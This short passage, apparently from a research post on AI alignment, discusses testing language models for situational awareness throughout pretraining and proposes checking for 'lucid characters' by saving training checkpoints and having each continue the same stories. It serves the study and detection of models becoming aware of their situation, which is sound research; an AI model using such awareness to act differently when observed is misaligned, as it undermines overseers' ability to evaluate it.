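A commenter on the post by Li and colleagues proposed testing for situational awareness throughout pretraining, so that developers could introduce their documents before any signs of it appeared. Developers could test for lucid characters in the same way, by saving copies of a model as it trains and having each copy continue the same stories. The copies would all be the same size, and if the training order were random, they would have learned from the same mix of data. If lucid characters became more common as the model's predictions improved, neither a later data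 cut-off nor a change of user could be the cause.
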